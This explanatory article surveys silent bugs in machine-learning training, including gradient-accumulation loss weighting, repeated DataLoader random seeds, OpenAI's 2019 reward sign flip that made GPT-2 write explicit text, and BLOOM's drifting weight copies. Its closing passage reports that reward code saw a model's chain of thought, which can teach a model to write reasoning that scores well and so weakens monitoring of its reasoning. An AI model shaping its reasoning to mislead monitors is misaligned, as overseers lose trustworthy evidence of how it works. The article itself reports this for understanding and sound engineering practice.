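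Their experiments still found higher losses every time, plausibly because short texts tend to have a higher loss per token. A model has little context for the first tokens of a text, so it predicts them less well. This pattern doesn't hold for every dataset, and it would probably reverse in fine-tuning data with many one-word answers that the model already knows.

### The case for giving every example equal weight

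Some readers doubted that this was an error. In *Bugs in LLM Training*, the Hacker News discussion, the user xcodevn called the old behavior "a feature, not a bug", because it gave every example equal weight, whereas the corrected code gives every token equal weight. A developer might well want to weight examples equally if a dataset contains short and long answers to equally important questions, because weighting by tokens lets the long answers dominate.

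Another user, oergiR, replied with an argument from probability theory. A language model assigns a probability to each token, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities. Training normally looks for the weights that make the data most probable (maximum likelihood). Since the loss of a token is −ln *p*, multiplying it by *c* has the same effect as raising *p* to the power *c*. In the earlier example, simple accumulation raises the probabilities in the short batch to a power of about 50 and those in the long batch to a power of about 0.5, and oergiR saw no justification for these exponents.

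That reply is correct for a single update. But ordinary full-batch training divides each batch's loss by that batch's token count, so a token counts for more in a batch with few tokens than in one with many, and the result isn't exact maximum likelihood over a whole dataset either.

A better answer to xcodevn is that the old code didn't give examples equal weight either, except when each small batch contained a single text. If a text of 10 tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens are in the same small batch, the loss function averages over all 1,010 tokens, so the long text has 100 times the influence of the short one. If they are in separate small batches, they have equal influence. The weighting thus depended arbitrarily on how the texts were grouped and on the small-batch size, which developers choose according to how much memory they have.

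Weighting examples equally is still a reasonable option if the developer asks for it. Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for its customers, lets users choose the number of tokens or the number of sequences as the denominator. Its documentation suggests the number of sequences for methods that learn by comparing whole answers. The default is the number of tokens, which makes the result independent of how the user splits the batch.

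### Effects on finished models

The published tests do not show how much the error damaged finished models. Daniel and Michael compared loss curves and adapter weights, and muellerzr compared loss curves. Neither post compares the benchmark scores of models trained with and without the fix.

A higher training loss in the old code doesn't show that the model was worse, because the two runs used different loss formulas. With the same weights, one formula can give 3.0 and the other 2.02. The user with the captioning model saw different losses on the first iteration, before training could have made the models differ. A fair test would score both finished models with the same formula on the same validation text.

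Six days after the original announcement, danielhanchen (2024) wrote on Reddit that fine-tuning with LoRA on Wikipedia text "incurs a significant penalty" under accumulation and that the problem was worse than he had first expected. The post's text includes no figure for the penalty and no benchmark scores.

In *Gradient accumulation causes worse generalization*, a PyTorch forum user reported a perplexity of 12.24 with accumulation and 12.02 without. Perplexity is *e* raised to the mean loss, so the difference in loss is about 0.018. The user saw slightly worse results on several tasks, mostly when combining accumulation with checkpointing, another method of saving memory. The user suspected a setting in the normalization layers or a numerical overflow. Unequal text lengths may have contributed, but the report doesn't establish that.

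The bug seems most likely to have done harm in fine-tuning on replies of very uneven length, because a one-word reply alone in its small batch would have influenced the weights as much as a reply of several pages. It would not have affected pretraining on blocks of equal length, so Daniel and Michael overstated the problem when they wrote that it affected everyone's training, including pretraining.

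### Repairing the repair

Transformers' *Release v4.46.0*, from late October 2024, lists three changes to gradient accumulation. One corrected the loss, another let users supply their own loss functions and loaded the small batches in advance, and a third extended the correction to all models. But the new code also had problems.

In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer*, a user of version 4.46.1 reported that the loss was much larger with accumulation than without. The user found a line in the source that multiplied the loss by the number of accumulation steps. The development version no longer did this.

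The correction also made custom loss functions harder to write, because they now had to divide by the Trainer's token count, `num_items_in_batch`. In November, laurb (2024) complained on the same forum that there was no indication of how to use it. In *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation*, jiosephlee took it to be the batch size times the number of accumulation steps, which is the number of examples, not tokens. Dividing by that number would make the loss many times too large without raising an error.

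Another defect did cause an error message. According to Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` not being an integer*, the count was stored in a form that could end up on a different GPU from the loss, which stopped the program.

Moving the division from one part of the software to another made it easier to divide twice. If the model's loss function has already divided by all the tokens in an update and the training loop then divides by the number of accumulation steps, the gradient is too small by that factor. Fireworks AI warns its users about this double normalization. The mistake is hard to see in a model trained with Adam, which largely cancels constant factors in the gradient. It matters more with SGD and with any rule that compares the gradient with a fixed limit.

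Problems also came back for particular models. A year after the general fix, Unsloth's November 2025 release notes listed pull request 3598, which corrected gradient accumulation for Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text (Unsloth, 2025).

In May 2026, Hugging Face's developers corrected the token count itself. A model cannot predict the first token of a text because nothing comes before it, so a text of 10 tokens contains only 9 predictions. According to Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses*, the Trainer had been counting the first token anyway. For two texts of 10 and 1,000 tokens, it would have divided by 1,010 instead of 1,008, making the loss about 0.2% too low. For a single text of 10 tokens, the loss would have been 10% too low. The code that muellerzr published in October 2024 counts tokens the same way, so the mistake probably dates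 from the original correction and lasted about nineteen months.

This error was much milder than the one it accompanied. The loss of every token in an update was divided by the same wrong count, so the tokens' relative weights were unaffected. The error disappears when a developer masks the beginning of each text, as is common in fine-tuning on replies, because the first token is then left out of the count.

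DeepSpeed, a library for training across many processors, had a related fault until August 2026. When a user combined two passes through the same model into one loss, the library divided the gradient from only one of the passes by the number of accumulation steps, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*. With four steps, the gradient from the other pass would be four times too large. Adam can't cancel this error, because the error changes the balance between the two parts of the gradient.

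The Trainer now counts only the tokens the model has to predict, and for other kinds of loss it counts all the labels. But according to Hugging Face's current documentation, if a custom loss function doesn't accept the token count, the Trainer still divides its result by the number of accumulation steps. If that function averages over tokens, the developer gets the same average of averages as before October 2024.

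## Why did data-loading workers repeat the same random augmentations?

Until June 2021, a PyTorch project that used NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, to generate its random augmentations could apply the same random changes in every data-loading process and repeat them in every epoch. As with gradient accumulation, PyTorch and NumPy each worked as their developers expected, and the error appeared only when someone used them together.

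### How the workers came to share one sequence

A single process (a running program) can take so long to decode, crop and flip images that the GPU has to wait. PyTorch's DataLoader, which assembles batches, can split this work among extra processes called workers. According to the PyTorch documentation page *torch.utils.data* (2025), the main process decides the order of the examples and tells each worker which ones to put in its next batch. The worker loads them, applies the augmentations and returns the finished batch.

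By default, the DataLoader starts new workers at the beginning of every epoch and shuts them down at the end. On Linux it starts them by forking, so each worker begins as a copy of the main process and its memory.

Each worker started with a copy of the main process's memory, including the state of NumPy's random number generator. The generator computes each number from its state and then advances the state, so workers that started with the same state drew the same sequence. The workers advanced only their own copies, which disappeared at the end of the epoch. The next epoch's workers then copied the main process's unchanged state and drew the same sequence again.

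PyTorch prevented this repetition in its own random number generator. At the start of each epoch, the main process draws a random number called the base seed, and each worker seeds PyTorch with the base seed plus its own worker number. Drawing the base seed advances the main process's generator, so the next epoch gets a different base seed. PyTorch also reseeded Python's built-in random module, but it did not reseed NumPy, which is a separate library.

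The following class returns one random number for each of eight examples, and the last line loads them with four workers:

```python
class RandomNumbers(Dataset):
    def __len__(self):
        return 8

    def __getitem__(self, index):
        return np.random.randint(1, 10000)

loader = DataLoader(RandomNumbers(), num_workers=4)
```

The GitHub user HamsterHuey (2019), in *Potential bug with identical augmentation across workers / epochs*, ran a similar class that also returned each worker's PyTorch seed. The NumPy numbers repeated across workers and epochs, while the PyTorch seeds did not:

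| Example | Worker | NumPy number, epoch 1 | NumPy number, epoch 2 | Last digits of PyTorch seed, epoch 1 | Last digits of PyTorch seed, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5764 | 5764 | 4054 | 7781 |
| 1 | 1 | 5764 | 5764 | 4055 | 7782 |
| 2 | 2 | 5764 | 5764 | 4056 | 7783 |
| 3 | 3 | 5764 | 5764 | 4057 | 7784 |
| 4 | 0 | 3552 | 3552 | 4054 | 7781 |
| 5 | 1 | 3552 | 3552 | 4055 | 7782 |
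| 6 | 2 | 3552 | 3552 | 4056 | 7783 |
| 7 | 3 | 3552 | 3552 | 4057 | 7784 |

The usual checks miss this repetition. A single worker prepares each batch and draws a series of different random numbers, so a developer who displays one batch of augmented photographs sees variety. The repetition shows only when someone compares batches from different workers or epochs. It also disappears when the developer turns the workers off, which PyTorch's documentation suggests for debugging because the error messages are easier to read. On Windows and macOS, Python starts each worker as a fresh process instead of copying the existing one, so a script could work correctly on a laptop and repeat its augmentations on a Linux server.

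### How many projects had the bug

In April 2021, the developer Tanel Pärnamaa, who had just made this mistake for the second time, published the results of a search for the bug in public code. Pärnamaa downloaded more than 100,000 GitHub repositories that import PyTorch and kept those that defined their own dataset class, used NumPy's random numbers with several workers, and were simple enough for a program to analyze. More than 95% of these had the bug.

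The denominator is the number of projects that passed this filter, which Pärnamaa didn't report. All of those projects met the conditions for the bug, so the figure measures how many developers failed to reseed NumPy. It excludes projects whose augmentations use PyTorch's own generator, which were safe. It also doesn't show that any model got worse, because the scan only looked for a pattern in source code and didn't train any models.

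The bug affected PyTorch's official tutorial on custom datasets, which uses NumPy to choose the corner of a random crop. Readers who followed its tip to use more workers for faster loading got identical crops from each worker. Pärnamaa also found the bug in NVIDIA projects and in OpenAI's code for a paper on energy-based models, a type of image generator, where the workers added identical noise to different images. In the official code for MelGAN, which generates audio, the workers applied identical random changes in volume.

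### How much variety the network loses

Suppose a developer trains on 50,000 images for 100 epochs with 8 workers, and each image needs one set of random numbers. Each worker handles about 6,250 images per epoch. With the bug, all eight workers use the same sets and repeat them every epoch. The whole run therefore contains about 6,250 different sets, 800 times fewer than the 5,000,000 that correct code would draw.

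That ratio overstates the damage if the loader shuffles the images. The main process shuffles them with PyTorch's generator, so the order changes every epoch, and an image that received the 17th set of random numbers in one epoch will probably receive a different set in the next. Over 100 epochs, an image would receive on average about 99 different sets out of the 6,250. If the augmentation only shifts an image by up to four pixels in each direction and sometimes flips it, there are 162 possible results (9 × 9 × 2), and the 6,250 sets will almost certainly produce all of them. The remaining defect is that eight consecutive batches receive the same changes, which seems unlikely to matter much.

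Without shuffling, nearly all the benefit of augmentation is lost. Each image keeps its place in the order and gets the same changes every time, such as the same crop, so the network sees the same 50,000 altered images 100 times. In the PyTorch forum thread *DataLoader workers generate the same random augmentations*, a user wrote that the repetition "completely ruins the entire idea of data augmentation". That was true of the user's own example, which didn't shuffle the data.

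The bug does the most harm when the code uses NumPy to choose which examples to load. Some dataset classes ignore the index they receive and pick an image at random. Shuffling the indices then has no effect, and the network would see at most about 6,250 of the 50,000 images in the entire run. In *Does __getitem__ of dataloader reset random seed?*, another forum thread, a user who drew samples inside the dataset class with eight workers got the same samples in every eight consecutive batches.

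These differences fit Pärnamaa's view that the bug barely affects some models and severely degrades others. Pärnamaa's model improved significantly after the fix, but the post includes no figures. HamsterHuey reported the bug to the developers of CenterNet, a program that detects objects in images, but only guessed that fixing it might improve performance.

The closest thing to a measurement of the bug's effect is the forum thread *Large differences in training runs depending on worker number*. A user ran one script with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers after fixing every seed except those of the workers, and the results differed widely. Repeated augmentations could explain this, but changing the number of workers also changes which random numbers each image receives in correct code, and nobody in the thread isolated the cause. None of these reports compares the same network trained with and without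 reseeding, using several seeds for each, so how much the bug reduced accuracy remains unknown.

### Documented behavior or a bug

For years, PyTorch left users to reseed NumPy themselves. Its documentation warned that workers might have identical seeds for other libraries, and its FAQ explained how to prevent this with `worker_init_fn`, a function that each worker runs when it starts. A forum user who had reported the repetition on GitHub concluded in *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?* that it was "not a bug, just a gotcha". Another user asked in *Strange behavior for DataLoader with random numbers* whether it was a bug or a feature, and decided it was a feature after a reply pointed to the documentation.

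This view is defensible because forking is supposed to copy memory, and a library that resets another library's random number generator changes something it doesn't own. By that standard, the DataLoader had no silent bug, just as Adam's penalty code correctly implemented its documented formula. But projects that used the DataLoader did have a silent bug, since their developers wanted different augmentations and didn't get them.

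Pärnamaa's scan is the best argument against leaving the matter to users. More than 19 in 20 developers failed to follow the warning, so it didn't work, and PyTorch's own tutorial contained the same mistake. Few people could have wanted the old behavior, and repeatable runs don't require it, because workers can have different seeds and still produce the same numbers each time the developer reruns the script with the same starting seed.

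The manual repair was also easy to leave incomplete. Adding the worker's number to NumPy's existing seed makes the workers differ, but every epoch still repeats the first epoch's random numbers. In the example above, the run would have 50,000 different sets of random numbers, up from 6,250 without the repair. Pärnamaa pointed this out and suggested also setting the main process's seed to an initial value plus the epoch number.

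Adding both the worker number and the epoch number to the initial seed creates another overlap. Worker 1 in epoch 0 gets the initial seed plus 1, and so does worker 0 in epoch 1. Eight workers and 100 epochs produce only 107 different seeds instead of 800, and therefore about 670,000 different sets of random numbers instead of 5,000,000. That is plenty for most purposes, but it shows how hard it is to reseed correctly by hand. HamsterHuey's version avoided the overlap by deriving NumPy's seed from PyTorch's, which changes unpredictably every epoch.

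### The change in PyTorch 1.9

PyTorch (2021) released version 1.9 on 15 June 2021, about two months after Pärnamaa's post. Since then, the DataLoader has given each worker its own NumPy seed by default. In the release notes' example, two workers running under version 1.8.1 both drew 340 and then 7512, in both epochs. Under version 1.9.0, the same program drew eight different numbers. The notes list this as a backward-incompatible change, not a bug fix. The change closed a GitHub issue that HamsterHuey had cited in July 2019.

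The developers soon had to revise the change because it relied on a NumPy seeding tool that older releases lacked. They had used the tool instead of the simpler approach of giving NumPy the same seed as Python's random module, because the two use the same algorithm and could have produced the same sequence. According to PyTorch's *[DataLoader] Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding*, the description of the follow-up change, the developers then wrote their own copy of the tool, which mixes the base seed and the worker number into a separate seed for NumPy.

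Anyone who still runs an older project with PyTorch 1.8.1 or earlier has the old behavior.

### What can still repeat in 2026

PyTorch still relies on forking. Python 3.14 changed its default way of starting processes on Linux, but the forum post *Torch.compile support for Python 3.14 completed* reports that this affected the DataLoader's tests, so the developers set the method back to forking. Workers therefore still inherit the main process's memory, and the DataLoader reseeds only three generators in each worker: Python's, PyTorch's and NumPy's global one. Many other libraries have their own random modules, according to the description of the follow-up change.

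A developer may also store a separate NumPy generator object in the dataset. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* documentation page warns that the global seed doesn't control these generators. Each worker receives a copy of the dataset and its generator, and all the copies start from the same state. This can also happen on Windows and macOS, because the main process sends each new worker a saved copy of the dataset.

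Some libraries have had to address this themselves. In a 2020 discussion reproduced by Lightrun, a maintainer of MONAI, a library for medical images, told users to reseed the library's augmentations in every worker. TorchSig, a library for radio signals, provides its own version of the DataLoader that seeds each worker differently and, according to its documentation, doesn't let users supply their own seeding function. Some automated rules, such as one from Network Perspective, also flag loaders without worker seeding.

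A more robust method computes each image's seed from a fixed number, the epoch and the image's index, so the result doesn't depend on which worker handles the image. The forum thread *New noise generation in DataLoader* describes a problem with this method. The `persistent_workers` option saves time by keeping workers running between epochs, but each worker then keeps the copy of the dataset it received at the start. Unless the code updates the epoch number in those copies, each image gets the same noise in every epoch.

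Training on several GPUs can bring the repetition back even for augmentations that use PyTorch's generator. Such training usually runs one copy of the script per GPU, each with its own workers. If every copy sets the same seed to make the run repeatable, their main processes draw the same base seed. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data._utils.worker* computes a worker's seeds from only the base seed and the worker number, so worker 0 on one GPU gets the same random numbers as worker 0 on every other GPU.

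With eight GPUs and 50,000 images, each epoch would use about 6,250 different sets of random numbers instead of 50,000. The sets would change between epochs, so 100 epochs would use about 625,000. Adding each GPU's number to its initial seed prevents the GPUs from using the same sets.

Workers can also duplicate the data itself. If a dataset is a stream that the program reads from beginning to end, each worker gets its own copy of the stream. PyTorch's documentation warns that the loader will then often return duplicates unless the developer tells each worker which part to read. If eight workers each read the whole stream, what the developer counts as one epoch contains every example eight times.

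## What happened when OpenAI's reward changed sign in 2019?

In 2019, a change to OpenAI's code flipped the sign of the reward in a training run, and a language model meant to write cheerful text learned to write only sexually explicit text. Like the repeated augmentations, the bug raised no error and the model kept learning, but anyone who read a sample could see that something was wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the incident in a single paragraph near the end.

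### The intended objective

The researchers fine-tuned the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program produces outputs, receives a number called the reward for each, and adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward had to come from people because no formula measures whether a story is cheerful.

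In the sentiment task, GPT-2 read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24. Labelers working through Scale AI saw four continuations of each excerpt and picked the most "positive and happy". About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a reward model, a second network that gives higher scores to the kind of continuation labelers choose. GPT-2 then wrote two million continuations, and the training program used the reward model's scores to update GPT-2's weights.

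A model trained only to maximize a score can learn to produce nonsense. In one test, the researchers replaced the labelers with a program that classified product reviews as positive or negative, and trained GPT-2 solely to maximize that program's positive score. The model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the program rated 99.97% positive on average.

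To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score *r*:

*R* = *r* − *β* · log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, and *ρ* is the probability that the original model gives to it. If training has made a continuation 20 times as probable, the logarithm of *π*/*ρ* is about 3. The average of this logarithm over the model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. *β* sets the strength of the penalty. In the sentiment task, the program adjusted *β* during training to keep the divergence near 10. Over a 24-token continuation, a divergence of 10 means that each token the model writes is typically about 1.5 times as probable as it was under the original model.

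The labelers judged only style, and the penalty was responsible for keeping the text coherent and on topic. The formula for the ideal model shows how the two parts combine:

*π* ∝ *ρ* · e^(*r*/*β*)

A continuation's new probability is its original probability times a factor that depends on its score. If *β* is 0.15, one extra point of score makes a continuation nearly 800 times as probable. Gibberish is still rare because its original probability is so close to zero.

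### What the bug did

Ziegler and colleagues report that a refactor, a rewrite of code that should leave its behavior unchanged, flipped the sign of their reward. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The model therefore optimized for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language.

Labelers picked the best of four continuations. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it expressed a positive attitude. They could still choose a sad continuation, so explicit text was likely to get the lowest scores, which the reversed objective favored. The model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only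 after it had finished.

The paragraph includes the phrase "very low ratings", but in the published experiments labelers chose the best of four texts instead of rating them. In an earlier version of the system, labelers rated texts from 1 to 10, so the incident may date from then.

### The four sign combinations

The explanation makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of *R*. Flipping *R* reverses both the score and the penalty, and the second flip restores the penalty. If "the reward" meant only the reward model's score *r*, the first flip would have left the penalty working and the text would already have been fluent and negative. Flipping the penalty too would then have made the text incoherent, which is the opposite of what happened.

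The table shows the possibilities for three invented continuations. The cheerful one scores 2, the explicit one scores −3, and a string of gibberish happens to score 3. The penalty is 1.5 for each readable text and 9 for the gibberish.

| What the bug flips | Objective | Cheerful text | Explicit text | Gibberish | What the model should learn to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *r* − penalty | 0.5 | −4.5 | −6 | Fluent, cheerful text |
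| Only the penalty | *r* + penalty | 3.5 | −1.5 | 12 | Gibberish |
| The whole reward | −*r* + penalty | −0.5 | 4.5 | 6 | Gibberish |
| The whole reward, and the penalty once more | −*r* − penalty | −3.5 | 1.5 | −12 | Fluent, explicit text |

In the two middle rows, the penalty has become a bonus for text that the original model would almost never write. The automatic adjustment of *β* would make this worse. It raises *β* by up to 2% per update when the divergence is too large, which normally pulls the model back. With the wrong sign, raising *β* would push the model further away, and *β* could double in 35 updates.

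Fluent text therefore implies that the penalty still had its correct sign in the final calculation, as in the last row. The paper doesn't show the faulty code, and several mistakes would have the same effect. For example, a programmer could misplace the minus sign and write −(*r* + penalty) instead of *r* − penalty.

### Whether the released code settles it

OpenAI published its training code in the repository *lm-human-preferences* (2019), created on 14 September 2019, five days before the company announced the research. The code is a working version, so it is unlikely to show what the mistake was. In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), three researchers ran this code and wrote their own version, and the two produced nearly identical learning curves on the style tasks. The released code also covers only the simpler setup, in which all labeling happens before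 reinforcement learning starts. The faulty run may have used the other setup, in which labeling continued during training.

Hugging Face suspects that the released code has a silent bug of its own. The code runs eight processes and gives each a different seed for generating text, but it shuffles the excerpts with the same seed in all of them.

The loss formula that Ziegler and colleagues print for the reward model is also missing a minus sign. It gives the loss as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeler's choice. Training minimizes the loss, so code that followed the formula literally would teach the reward model to give the labelers' favorites the lowest scores. With a working KL penalty, GPT-2 would then learn to write fluent text that labelers disliked. The omission is presumably only a misprint, since the finished models did learn what labelers preferred.

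Hugging Face's explanation of the penalty contains a similar mistake. It multiplies the log ratios by *β* and adds the result to the score instead of subtracting it. In its example, a three-token response has a score of 0.4 and log ratios that add up to 0.261. With *β* at 0.15, the reward would be 0.439 instead of 0.361. The current documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, subtracts the same product.

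Adding the penalty is also correct if the program has already made the product negative. But copying a line from a program that uses one convention into a program that uses the other will reverse the penalty. Programs estimate the divergence by subtracting one log probability from another, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, so swapping the two log probabilities also reverses the penalty. Neither mistake changes the type or dimensions of any value, so the program would still run.

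### What the case shows about silent bugs

The sign flip was a silent bug, but there was little masking. Reading a few samples was enough to find it, without a benchmark, a second implementation or a careful comparison of seeds. The researchers noticed it when they woke up and looked, whereas the flaw in Adam's weight decay lasted almost three years in public code. Bugs in the reward code of later, much larger runs have sometimes been harder to spot.

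The training statistics could have looked normal. The program was maximizing −*r* − penalty, which would have risen during training, as the correct reward does in a successful run. If the program was adjusting *β* automatically, the divergence would also have stayed near its target. Only the reward model's score, plotted separately with its original sign, would have fallen. The paper doesn't report which of these numbers the researchers recorded.

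In the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues write that when labeling, reward modeling and reinforcement learning all run together, a bug in any one of them would "break the entire training process". The sign error, however, broke none of them. The optimizer worked, the text was fluent, and the reward model had evidently learned which texts labelers rejected. These parts would work equally well for the intended aim and for its opposite, so their success is no evidence that the aim is correct.

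The paper mentions a refactor but no typo, named culprit or time of day, although popular retellings often say that one researcher deleted a minus sign before going home and created an evil AI. The paper also doesn't report the feedback loop that some retellings describe, in which labelers kept rejecting explicit text, the reward model got better at recognizing it, and the reversed sign made each rejection encourage more of it. That could have happened if labeling continued during the run, but it wasn't needed to produce explicit text, because labels collected before the run would already have taught the reward model to score such text low.

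The text was "maximally bad output", as the paper puts it, only according to one set of instructions to labelers, and the penalty limited how far the model could move toward such text.

A forum post, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, argued that this seemed to be "the exact type of issue" that could cause an outcome worse than human extinction. The incident supports part of this argument, since a coding error reversed a system's aim without damaging its abilities. But the reversed model produced a specific kind of bad text because the instructions had singled out a category as the worst and the penalty kept the model coherent. Two of the three wrong combinations in the table would have produced a useless model. The case doesn't show how often such errors happen or how often developers would miss them in a more powerful system.

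### The Andon cord

Ziegler and colleagues suggested borrowing a practice from Toyota's factories, where a worker who sees a fault can pull the Andon cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the assembly line. Any labeler would be able to stop a training run in the same way. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), repeats the proposal.

The proposal implies that labelers were seeing the explicit text while the model was learning to write it. In the continuous-labeling setup, they received samples from the current model and, according to OpenAI, typically returned an answer in about 30 minutes. People were probably reading the output that night, but none of them could stop the run.

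The labeling system also gave labelers no way to object. In the published version, a labeler answered each question with the number of the best of four continuations. If all four were explicit, the labeler could only pick one, and the program would record a valid answer. The program paused when it had too few labels but had no rule for labels that showed something was wrong.

An automatic alarm on the model's win rate might have worked too. During continuous labeling, the program measured progress by sending out some questions with two continuations from the original model and two from the current one. Labelers who followed the instructions would have rejected the explicit texts almost every time, so the current model's win rate would have dropped towards zero. A correctly trained sentiment model won 88% of such comparisons.

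If every labeler could stop training, some would stop runs that were working properly, because labelers often disagree. On the sentiment task, a researcher and a labeler picked the same continuation only 44% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. But pausing a run while a researcher reads a few samples does little harm, and labelers would not need fine judgment to notice that every story had turned into pornography.

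Letting labelers stop training would not help when they like the wrong output. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, with the correct sign on the reward. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, so they would have had no reason to stop the run. The researchers thought the human summaries captured the overall message better, and suspected that labelers were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

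## Which defects went unnoticed in large training runs?

The reversed GPT-2 model was easy to catch because anyone could read its output. In larger runs since then, some defects have damaged properties that don't show up in the text or the loss curve. The best documented case occurred in 2022, when copies of the same weights drifted apart unnoticed for ten days while the research collaboration BigScience was training BLOOM.

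### BLOOM's drifting copies

BLOOM's training run used 384 GPUs for about three and a half months, or roughly 1 million compute hours, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. The model was too large for one GPU, so the software split it up in several ways. One method, tensor parallelism, cuts each layer's large weight matrices into slices and puts each slice on a different GPU. Four GPUs shared each layer, according to *tr11 176B ML*, BigScience's notes on the run. The software didn't slice the normalization layers because they hold less than 1% of the weights. Each of the four GPUs kept a full copy of these layers, and the copies should have stayed identical.

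The defect was in gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update. If the overall size of the gradient, called its norm, is above a limit, the optimizer scales every gradient down by the same factor. BLOOM's limit was 1, so a norm of 2 would halve them all. A DeepSpeed developer had written BLOOM's optimizer that January for the bf16 number format. Jiang and colleagues explain that the optimizer clipped the unsliced layers only on the first GPU. In a step with a norm of 2, one copy of a normalization weight would have received half the gradient that the other three received.

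Adam-type optimizers such as BLOOM's largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient, but this factor applied only in steps where the gradient norm was above the limit. The first copy therefore built up different running averages and received different updates. In a log line that BigScience kept from the end of the first pass through the data, the norm was 0.132, far below the limit, so the copies may have separated mainly in unusual steps and early in the run. The program never compared the copies, so it didn't correct the differences between them.

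BLOOM's loss and accuracy stayed normal during training even though the four GPUs that shared each layer held different copies of its normalization weights. This was probably because each GPU always used its own copy with its own slices of the other weights, so the slices could adjust to that copy. The validation loss was computed with the same arrangement. The model worked when split across the GPUs this way, but the developers had no single set of normalization weights to save as the finished model.

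The smooth curve was also reassuring because the team had earlier spent months on a 104-billion-weight model in fp16, another 16-bit format, and its loss kept diverging until the attempt failed. Hugging Face cites BLOOM's loss graph as a sign that bf16 had made training "a relatively smooth process". That was a fair comparison of the two number formats, but the graph couldn't show that the new optimizer was treating four copies differently.

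The developers found the problem by luck while investigating another error. Otherwise, they would have run into it when they merged the four copies into one file, either at the end of training or when they changed the number of GPUs. Training had begun on 11 March. On 24 March, the GitHub user thomasw21 (2022) proposed a temporary fix, *Sync layer norm*, which averaged the four copies every time the network processed a batch. A permanent fix was harder because the optimizer keeps a more precise copy of every weight. It updates that copy and then rounds it to bf16, so it would soon have overwritten a correction made only to the bf16 weights.

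The interim repair also had a bug. The function that added up the four copies overwrote the stored weights with the sum, making them about four times too large. This time a test that resumed a saved run stopped with an error message, and thomasw21 changed the code to add up duplicates instead.

Jiang and colleagues write in one place that merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine days after the discovery, and in another that diagnosis and repair took twelve. In ten days, 384 GPUs use about 92,000 GPU-hours, around 9% of the run. The team repaired the weights instead of starting again, so it presumably kept most of that work.

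Merging copies that have drifted apart also makes the model worse. Jiang and colleagues measured this in a small language model trained with the same bug. Merging its copies after 2,000 steps raised the validation loss by 1.14% and the test loss by 2.74%, and merging after 4,000 steps raised them by 3.05% and 4.67%. These figures don't transfer to BLOOM, which was much larger and had a different gradient history, but they suggest that the longer a drift goes undetected, the more merging harms the model.

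When BigScience's team halved the number of machines in July, it had to merge and re-split the weights. According to its notes, the team still expected averaging the slices to cause a tiny difference in the loss. If the slices had been identical copies, averaging them would have changed nothing.

### BloombergGPT's weight decay

Bloomberg mistakenly applied weight decay to some of the scale factors in the normalization layers of BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights. The 2023 paper that introduced the model includes a log of the training.

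Weight decay wrongly applied to scale factors is hard to see in any single step. At BLOOM's peak learning rate of 0.00006 and decay strength of 0.1, each step would shrink a scale factor by 0.0006%. A factor that started at 1 and received no gradient would fall to 0.994 after 1,000 steps at that rate, and to about 0.55 after 100,000. In practice, gradients offset some of this shrinkage, and later weights can grow to make up for a weaker signal. Unlike BLOOM's drift, the decay affects every copy equally, so comparing GPUs would not reveal the mistake. A developer has to check the scale factors themselves or the list of weights that the optimizer exempts from decay.

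### A rare fault in GPT-4.5's training

In April 2025, OpenAI published a discussion among people who had worked on GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. One story concerned `torch.sum`, PyTorch's function for adding numbers. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, reports that a problem with this function led to "silent correctness failures" that took extensive debugging to isolate.

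*GPT-4.5*, a web page of notes on the model, quotes the speakers describing a crash that occurred once every hundred or every thousand steps and was "very easy to dismiss". A crash is not a silent bug, so the quotes confirm only a rare fault whose cause stayed hidden. Wrong results may have occurred alongside the crashes, but the only evidence for them is one sentence in a second-hand summary.

Judging from the quotations, the cause was hard to find because the fault was in rarely used code. OpenAI mostly used its own GPU routines, written in a language called Triton, and used PyTorch's versions only in a few corner cases that hardly affected speed. A fault in a rarely used routine appears only when the data triggers it, so it looks much like failing hardware, and with many thousands of GPUs, some hardware is always failing. The team had built tools to distinguish hardware faults, corrupted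 data, machine learning bugs and timing errors.

One speaker estimated that about half the times the run looked really bad, it was a false alarm. Stopping for every oddity would have been very expensive, so the team had to tolerate some unexplained behavior, which meant a real bug could go unexamined. In this case the team kept looking, as a matter of discipline.

### Reasoning text in Anthropic's reward code

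In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed an error that harmed a safety property, not the model's performance. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that reward code could see the model's chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, and an episode is one attempt at a task, which the reward code then scores.

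Anthropic's policy was not to let the chain of thought affect the reward, apart from some filtering of training data taken from earlier models. People and monitoring programs check the reasoning for misbehavior. If the reward depends on the reasoning, the model learns to write reasoning that scores well, which makes it worse evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

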